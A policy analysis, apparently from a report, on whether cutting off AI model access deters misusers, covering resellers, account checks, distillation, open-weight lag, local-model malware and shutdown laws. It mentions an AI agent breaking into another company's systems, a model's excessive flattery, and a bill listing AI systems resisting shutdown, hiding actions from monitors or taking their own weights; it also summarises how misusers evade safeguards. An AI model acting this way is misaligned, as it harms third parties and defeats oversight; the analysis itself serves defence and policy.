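A revoked user who returns through a reseller may not get the same model back. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 resellers, which they call shadow APIs, whose services appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 connections to named models at three of these resellers by comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed the identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On one set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the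 resellers.

More recent tests had similar results. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 relay services with the official versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price gave detectably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Different answers also don't prove that a relay substituted a cheaper model, because it may instead have changed the instructions or reused an old answer.

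The service can change from week to week. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had started or stopped differing from the official version. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied had closed by the time the paper was finished.

Some sellers defraud their customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

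Poor service from resellers makes returning less valuable to a revoked user, at no cost to the provider. If a misuser has access through resellers 94% of the time, but only 13 of every 24 connections lead to the real model, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the misuser would have the real model about 51% of the time. This estimate probably overstates the loss for a careful buyer, who can test a service and leave if it is poor, and it does not apply to a company such as MiniMax that runs its own reseller. Bad resellers therefore probably hinder casual misusers most.

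Both studies covered services that researchers or ordinary English-speaking customers could use. Criminal markets may offer better or worse ones. The vendor that offered Okta a "created" account for an AI video service, supposedly safer than a stolen one, had a history of defrauding buyers.

### Barriers to re-entry and their costs

Providers can make revocation last longer by shortening L, lengthening R, or making linked credentials fail together. They can also reduce what a misuser gains from each account. Most countermeasures affect only one or two of these.

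| Countermeasure | Main effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Longer R for new accounts | Less privacy, and no access for people without accepted documents |
| Payment checks | Longer R, and easier linking of accounts | Harder sign-up for people without a suitable card |
| Short-lived credentials | Shorter L for stolen keys | Extra work for developers |
| Sharing indicators | Bans that reach several services at once | Mistakes that follow innocent users from one company to another |
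| Lawsuits | Longer R for everyone who depends on one operator | Money and time |
| Limits on what answers reveal | Less value from each account | Some blocked requests from lawful customers |

Identity checks are the most direct way to lengthen R. According to Okta, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government-issued document and a live selfie. Anthropic can also require a check when an account shows signs of resale or seems to belong to someone in an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

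Such checks burden large operators far more than individuals. If each check takes ten minutes of a real person's time, an operator with 20,000 accounts needs more than 3,300 hours of it. The checks are therefore better suited to stopping distillation than to stopping a criminal who wants one exploit. Alibaba's distillation campaign ran from May to July 2026, after the checks had begun, but Anthropic was checking only some accounts, so the campaign is weak evidence against checking all of them.

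Someone with a stolen key can avoid identity checks because the key's owner has already passed them. If providers made fraudulent accounts much harder to open, resellers would probably rely more on theft, and victims like METR would bear more of the cost. Criminals can also use other people's identities to pass checks. One group Anthropic investigated tricked people into completing real identity checks for other online services, then took over the verified sessions.

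Identity checks considerably reduce users' privacy. A journalist or dissident may have good reasons not to link a passport to their questions, and a company that stores copies of passports becomes a target for thieves. Checks aimed at particular regions can also single out lawful users. Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, but said it would remove the system because it had developed other methods.

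Payment checks have a similar purpose but reveal less about the user. They are more useful for linking accounts, as with DeepSeek's shared payment methods, than as a barrier, since the distillation campaigns used stolen and virtual cards. Google requires new cloud customers to register a card before they receive free credit, yet Okta found signs that one reseller had been using Google's service. Ending free trials would remove one cheap source of accounts, but it would also exclude students and small companies that use them honestly.

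Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys, which replace a password with a secret tied to the user's device. It says it has not yet seen a passkey in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That is encouraging, but Okta sells passkey systems, and fraudsters have little reason to deal with passkeys while so many services don't require them. Okta accepts that passkeys won't stop a determined person from opening one account, but claims they make it uneconomic to open thousands.

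Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use each stolen token (L). If tokens expire after an hour and a thief needs 30 minutes to steal the next one, the thief has access two-thirds of the time, however slowly the provider notices the theft. The burden is fairly small, since it falls mainly on developers who have to update their software. Short-lived credentials are a good defence against key theft but almost irrelevant to the campaigns that used pools of fraudulent accounts, because the owner of a fraudulent account can renew its token like any other customer.

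When companies share indicators, such as the internet addresses a network uses, a ban can take effect in several places at once. This matters even for a single model, because customers can reach Claude through Anthropic or a cloud company. Anthropic has shared indicators with cloud providers, other AI developers and the authorities. Team Cymru gave the AI companies concerned the addresses of the relays it had found.

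IP addresses don't reliably identify misusers, many of whom send their traffic through residential proxy networks. A reported address may therefore belong to a household that has done nothing wrong. If five companies act on the same mistaken report, an innocent person loses access to five services and may not know whom to ask for a correction. A shared list therefore needs expiry dates for its entries and an appeal process that works at every company using it.

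Restricting zero data retention conflicts more sharply with privacy. The virologists' platform used it to hide what its customers were asking, and Anthropic argues that providers need some stored data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. But hospitals and law firms choose zero retention to protect their patients and clients. Ending it for everyone would expose a lot of confidential material to find a small number of misusers.

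Companies have also sued the people who supply access. The best-known example is Microsoft's case against Storm-2139. The group used credentials stolen from Microsoft's customers to get into its Azure OpenAI service, removed some of the safeguards and sold the ability to make harmful images. Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Cabra describes the operation as dismantled.

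A case like this can lengthen R for all of a group's customers at once, because they have to find another supplier. It can also force companies to act when they would not act on a complaint. Okta reported a reseller to Cloudflare, which carried traffic for the reseller's websites. Cloudflare placed a warning on one site but, as of mid-July 2026, had declined to act against another. A lawsuit has less effect when there are thousands of other suppliers or the defendants are beyond the court's reach. Fortune (2026) noted in February that Anthropic had not announced lawsuits against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

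Anthropic's most successful measure so far limits what distillers can collect rather than trying to keep them out. It protects Claude's reasoning, the working that the model produces before an answer, which is the most useful material for training a competitor. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, gives early evidence that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the amount of reasoning distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". If the amount collected is proportional to the number of accounts, a distiller that used to need 3,500 accounts would now need between 35,000 and 350,000 to collect the same amount.

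Distillers will look for ways around these defences. One company had earlier sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but adds that lawful customers may have to pay for blocked requests. At that rate, a developer who sends a million requests could have up to 1,000 of them wrongly blocked. The method also works better against distillation than against other misuse, because a criminal who wants a working exploit needs only the answer, not the reasoning.

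Much of the demand for resellers comes from people who mean no harm. The 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues found were written mostly by people working in places such as China, where US providers restrict access, and 116 had passed peer review. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself. These customers help pay for the networks, and their ordinary requests hide the harmful ones. Letting more of them buy access openly would probably shrink the reseller market. However, Anthropic restricts sales in China on national-security grounds, and open sales would also make access easier for the distillers.

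Admitting very few people seems to be the strongest barrier. Anthropic has not observed any distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are unavailable to the general public. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal stole API keys for models already on sale but never reached the unreleased one. A stolen key gives access to a model only if the key's owner has access, and few people have access to a restricted model. The restriction also keeps out nearly everyone who would have used the model lawfully.

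## Other providers and models run locally

A misuser permanently banned from one model can still turn to every other model. The fourth premise is that none of these is an adequate substitute. Even a perfectly enforced ban removes only the lost model's capability advantage over the best substitute. If both can do the job equally well, the misuser loses only the time spent switching.

Researchers usually express the gap between hosted and open-weight models in months. If open-weight models reach an ability g months after hosted ones, revoking access can withhold that ability for at most about g months after it first appears, because after that anyone can download a model that has it. If the provider revokes access m months after the ability appears, at most about g − m of those months remain, and if m exceeds g, revocation no longer withholds the ability.

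Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1's score on an index of many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at 64 days. Someone Anthropic banned on the day of release would therefore have waited at most 64 days for an open-weight model that scored as well. Someone banned on 1 October would have waited at most 34 days, and someone banned on 5 November would not have had to wait.

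They would still not have had the best model. By 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each ability eventually becomes available to everyone, but new abilities keep appearing, so someone who can use only open-weight models may stay a few months behind indefinitely.

### Measuring the gap

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests). Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. CAISI (2026) examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the same model's hacking skills. Lee and Barry (2026),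 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Abilities covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May | The best available each day | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
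| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 months |

Some of the differences come from when the lag is measured. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in its period, which gives a longer lag than measuring only on release days.

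Researchers also define catching up differently. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times with resampled test results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

The choice of tests can matter even more. Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, which makes the models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4–6 months behind on the public ones and 8–10 months behind on those with secret questions. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for a similar reason. CAISI's use of some private tests may partly explain why it reached a much higher figure in the spring, which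 Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Open-weight models also lag further behind on long tasks. AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its best-known long test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer lag on such attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of these networks.

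Companies keep some of their best models private, so comparisons with publicly available models understate how far ahead the leading companies are. Public models are still usually the right comparison for judging revocation, because they are the only ones an ordinary customer could lose access to.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, but Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from three months to four. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, made in April 2026, and six months later they still had not. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, though they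 caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

For the newest abilities, g is therefore unknown. When the lag is measured by looking back from an open-weight model, it covers only abilities that such models already have, so the abilities that take longest to copy are the last to be included in the average.

### What distillation contributes

Distillation, as in the campaigns against Claude, may help explain why the gap is so small, because it lets a developer copy some of a closed model's skills without repeating all the research behind them. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

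Some observers think models trained this way are weaker than their scores suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly on difficult hacking tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests more generally that open-weight models can look strong but do less well on unfamiliar problems. Anthropic competes with the companies that make these models, but the results on private benchmarks also support Clark's view.

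There is also evidence that a distilled model can be better than the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test based on security flaws that the testers themselves had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting these flaws, though the test had only ten scenarios. Copying alone is unlikely to produce that result, so if the allegation is true, Z.ai's own training probably contributed.

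Anthropic's new protections against distillation may help settle the question. If distillers really collect much less of Claude's reasoning, and that reasoning was important, the lag should lengthen over the next few releases, unless they copy another company's models instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only weeks after Anthropic announced its early results, so it is too soon to tell.

### Moving to another provider

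A misuser who loses access to one hosted model can open an account with a competitor, in which case it does not matter that open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, so someone banned from one would have lost very little cyber capability by moving to the other.

Revocation by one company therefore works only if the others also refuse. Suppose eight providers offer a good enough model, and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing a particular misuser. The chance that all eight refuse is only 66% (0.95⁸). Providers can improve on this by sharing information about misusers, but one capable provider that doesn't take part is enough to give a misuser access again.

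Some providers may not object to the request. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 also assists with exploit development and blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 tested US models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. If Claude would refuse a task, a weaker model that agrees to help may be more useful, so the measured gap can overstate how much someone misusing Claude would lose by switching.

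Switching can also save money. AISI estimates that, at the companies' advertised prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same number of tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Hosts of open-weight models can also close accounts, but their customers can use the same model elsewhere. Hosts would therefore have to coordinate even more consistently than developers of closed models, whose customers may have to adjust their software and instructions when they switch. Coordination between hosts matters most for models that few people can run themselves.

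### The cost of running a model at home

The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would occupy 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in fast memory would take 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. A government or a rich criminal group could buy these, but most people would have to rent them from a company that can end the rental.

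Weaker hardware can also make a long job impractically slow. A computer that processed 100 tokens a second, counting both reading and writing, would need more than 11 days to process the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each simulated attack. Many attacks would use fewer tokens, and a misuser who isn't in a hurry could wait, but an intruder who needs answers while inside a company's network probably could not.

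Smaller models fit on a home computer but are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. Combined with the newer estimates, this gives a rough idea of how much further behind a misuser falls with each loss of access.

| Access the misuser has lost | Best remaining substitute | Lag behind the best closed model |
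|---|---|---|
| One closed provider | A rival's closed model | Often little or none |
| All closed providers | A large open-weight model on rented machines | About 3–7 months |
| All closed providers and all hosts | A smaller model on a home computer | Up to about a year |

If these figures are right, full cooperation from hosts could delay an individual misuser by as much as another five to nine months, about as long as a ban by every closed provider would. It would make much less difference to a group that owns its hardware.

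### Models that run on a victim's computer

Malware can avoid a provider's control altogether by using a model that runs on the victim's computer or the attacker's. The best-known example is PromptLock, a proof of concept by researchers at New York University, who called it Ransomware 3.0. The security company ESET found it in August 2025 and at first took it for real ransomware. The program carried written instructions, which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models turned into working code during the attack.

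OpenAI could not have cut PromptLock off from the model. But *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models need more computing power than a victim's machine usually has. An attacker could run the model on a separate server instead. The infected computers would then depend on their connection to that server, and defenders could try to cut that connection as they would a botnet's command-and-control (C2) channel.

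Hortea and colleagues tested whether much smaller models would be good enough to build into the malware itself. They asked seven models, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, to write programs that list the contents of folders and programs that give an intruder continuing access to a computer. The models had to write both kinds in Python and in Lua, a less common programming language.

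The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder performed best. When the researchers described the task as an algorithm and included examples, at least one of the model's five attempts worked 100% of the time for three of the four combinations of program and language, and 99.2% of the time for the fourth. This measure can overstate a model's reliability. If each attempt worked 60% of the time, at least one of five would work about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), and the malware would still have to find out which one had worked.

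Larger models were not consistently better. How the researchers described the task affected the results more than their other prompting techniques did. Much of the success therefore depended on people who already knew what the program should do. Hortea and colleagues conclude that even models this small are still too demanding for widespread use in malware, but expect this to change.

An attacker does not have to bring a model if the victim's computer already has one. Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a small model that summarises web pages and does similar jobs without sending anything to Google. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) tested what an intruder could do with Gemini Nano after breaking into a computer. In their simulation, the model had to read a password in a photograph, unlock an archive, find the one file out of five that contained a secret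 key, and copy it.

Gemini Nano succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts (82%) when the researchers gave it a numbered plan and a checklist. Its success rate fell to 60% when it had only a general goal, because it repeated steps and did not always recognise that it had found what it needed. Of the nine failures with a plan, seven ran out of steps after the model misread the password, and in the other two it copied the wrong file. The researchers tested this on one laptop, in a scenario they had designed, so the 82% is weak evidence of how often a real attack would work.

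In a separate test on 500 files, the model found 93% of those that contained passwords or other secrets. About a third of the files it flagged contained none. An intruder might accept that error rate, since checking a few extra files is easier than reading every file.

Fleshman and Lucas stress that a model run locally has "no API key to cancel" and no provider watching for abuse. Whoever manages the computer can still intervene. For example, a company can disable or delete Gemini Nano through Chrome's settings, but its employees then lose the features that use it. None of the relevant restrictions is on by default.

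Attackers can also use models on other people's servers. Many people run open-weight models with a free program called Ollama, and some leave it open to the internet. In January 2026 SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported finding about 175,000 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half were set up to let the model use tools, so it could trigger actions in other software as well as write text.

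The number available on any given day would have been smaller, because the total includes servers that were open only briefly. An open server was not necessarily misused. But strangers can use the models on these servers without a credential, and no single company can shut them all off. Each owner has to notice the problem and close their own server.

### Which tasks need the best model

A six-month-old model is good enough for many purposes. Revoking access prevents a task only if the lost model can do it and the best available substitute can't. On Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, the best closed models scored 171 and GLM-5.3 scored 160, so revoking access to the closed models could prevent only tasks that needed a score above 160 and no higher than 171.

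Much of what misusers want probably falls below this range. The x47.c botnet used Grok only to pick from a short list of actions, and criminals mostly ask AI for help with research and troubleshooting. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) calls GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 "genuinely capable" of many of the programming tasks that made Claude a commercial success.

An attacker banned from every closed model could still use open-weight models, which can also do some difficult and dangerous work. Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) later used the model to study Firefox security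 fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Other tasks still showed a wide gap in the summer of 2026. In their joint assessment, AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose. Kimi K3 did not do this for any of the flaws, but it made partial progress, scoring 32% overall compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

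Kimi K3 also trailed in the 32-step attack on a simulated network, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If attempts were independent, the best model would need two for a 90% chance of at least one success, and Kimi K3 would need 22.

Making 22 attempts on a copy of a network mainly takes time and money, but on a real network each failed attempt could alert the defenders. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it probably overstates how dangerous both kinds of model would be against a well-protected company. It may also understate how much an attacker loses by switching to a less reliable model.

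That loss may not last. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on a set of long hacking tasks used by Irregular, a security company. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026 and that Kimi K3 has since solved some too. It also reports that Kimi K3 was considerably more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions.

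Even a delay of a few months is useful if defenders act during it. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before anyone can exploit them with an unrestricted model. This helps only if the fixes reach users, so a company that takes a year to install updates gains little from six months' warning.

Better models can also keep defenders ahead after open-weight models have caught up with an earlier standard. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The study found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were about 5.7 months behind. Someone limited to open models could therefore handle tasks about half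 as long as someone with the best closed model could, and this ratio would hold as long as the doubling rate and the lag stayed the same.

Being limited to weaker models matters most when the misuser has to compete with people who use better ones. An attacker trying to get into a well-defended network may be at a lasting disadvantage, because the defenders' tools also improve. If a task never gets harder, revocation can only delay the misuse until an open-weight model is good enough for the task. For example, a model that can break into an old factory computer today will still be able to do so next year if the computer is never updated.

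## Whether providers and governments will cut access

Providers close accounts every day, and Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The fifth premise, that the provider is willing to act, therefore mostly holds for individual accounts. Withdrawing a whole model is a much harder decision. It would stop a misuser who has hundreds of accounts, or one using a key whose theft nobody has noticed, but it would also take the model away from every lawful user.

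### What a full withdrawal costs

The most obvious cost of cutting access is lost revenue. A model that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day. Withdrawing it for 19 days, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, would cost the provider up to $26 million during that time. The total loss would be smaller if customers switched to the provider's other models, and larger if they moved to a competitor and didn't return. By contrast, closing a $200-a-month account costs the provider at most $2,400 a year.

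Customers' own services may also stop working. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) warns that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths or serious economic harm. Customers may then have legal claims, because some contracts guarantee a minimum uptime. A guarantee of 99.9% allows less than nine hours of interruption a year, and a 19-day withdrawal would last about 50 times as long.

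The first company to withdraw a model may lose customers to competitors whose models are just as dangerous but still on sale, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. O'Brien and colleagues think regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to overcome this.

### Options short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* is an early account of how a provider could restrict a model after releasing it. It describes five kinds of restriction:

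- Limits on users, such as blocking some of them or keeping only an approved list.
- Limits on how often people can use the model.
- Limits on what the model can do, such as filtering out dangerous answers.
- Limits on its purpose, such as forbidding its use in high-stakes work.
- Shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

A provider can combine a usage limit with exemptions for approved customers. In one hypothetical example, a company raises its limit on requests, and users build autonomous agents that were impractical under the old limit. Some use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding safeguards.

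In another example, the model of a company's rival leaks, and people use it to develop attacks that defeat the filters on the company's own hosted model. The company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

Much of the advice is about preparation. A company should decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown and who can order one at night. It should arrange backup systems for customers whose work affects safety, and write exceptions into its contracts so that it isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model because it promised constant service. O'Brien and colleagues limit this advice to hosted models, because a developer cannot enforce most of these restrictions on a model that people have downloaded.

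### How quickly companies have withdrawn models

| Model or feature | Date | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay chatbot | March 2016 | Offensive posts | Withdrawn after 16 hours |
| Meta's Galactica | November 2022 | False answers | Withdrawn after three days |
| An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o | April 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | Reversal began after three days |
| Image editing in xAI's Grok | January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Restricted in stages over about two weeks |
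| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Withdrawn within hours of a government order |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica had been available too briefly for many services to depend on them. They worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once customers had built on it. The later cases do not show otherwise. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, so its customers kept a working model, and xAI restricted one feature while the rest of Grok stayed available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only days. No company in the five cases chose, for safety reasons, to withdraw a model that customers had relied on for months.

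The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the best test of the fifth premise, and Anthropic did not want to withdraw it. In *The Anthropic episode*, a review of the press reports, law professor Théodore Christakis of the University of Grenoble Alpes writes that the US government reportedly asked Anthropic to pull the models voluntarily for all users before it issued the order, and that the process came down to a 90-minute ultimatum.

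Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

Anthropic's reluctance may therefore reflect a judgement about the danger as well as the cost. Outsiders will struggle to separate the two, because a company that would lose money from a withdrawal also has a reason to think the danger is small. In Anthropic's favour, Christakis cites a report in *The New York Times* that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

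The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access came back in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that a government letter dated 26 June allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, much like the approved lists in *Deployment corrections*. Anthropic had disabled the models in less than five hours, but getting permission for this first exception took two weeks.

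Christakis thinks the government used export controls because it had no clear power to shut down a model for Americans. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to technology. The president can use the main emergency-powers law only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to banning a product, and no US agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can recall a drug.

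### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a power on 23 July 2026 in H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had broken into another company's systems.

The bill covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or similar means. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year to be covered. Companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

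Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
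- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights.

This list mainly covers AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. A criminal who uses a model to write malware might trigger it only after causing enormous damage. The most expensive known thefts of API access cost their victims about $1 million each, a hundredth of the bill's threshold. The bill would still require companies to be able to suspend accounts that break the law or their terms of service, which the large providers can already do.

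If a covered incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system.

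The bill also describes graduated steps that the department should consider when it writes the detailed rules. Before shutting a model down, companies could slow it, limit users' access or computing power, disable a capability, or suspend the system. They could also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. These steps could apply when there is a credible risk of an incident, whereas an emergency order requires one to have already happened.

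A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company would have to obey in the meantime, so a mistaken order could last a week before anyone had to review it. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company earning exactly $500 million a year from its model, the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times the model's daily revenue. For one earning $50 billion, it would be about 15%, so a large company might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to switch its model off. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

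The bill has made little progress. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) notes that before the election President Trump threatened to veto Democratic legislation, though AI is one of the few subjects with bipartisan support.

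In September, Republican senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a shutdown mechanism but let companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the attempt (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Senate negotiators were also drafting a broader law that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

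### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026.

Under the article, the Commission can "request" a withdrawal, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. In practice, the Commission can therefore require a withdrawal, although it cannot switch off the provider's servers itself.

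The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with "systemic risk" (roughly, one of the most capable models) offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern. This process suits a persistently unsafe model better than an attack that ends within a day.

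### Open-weight models and copies abroad

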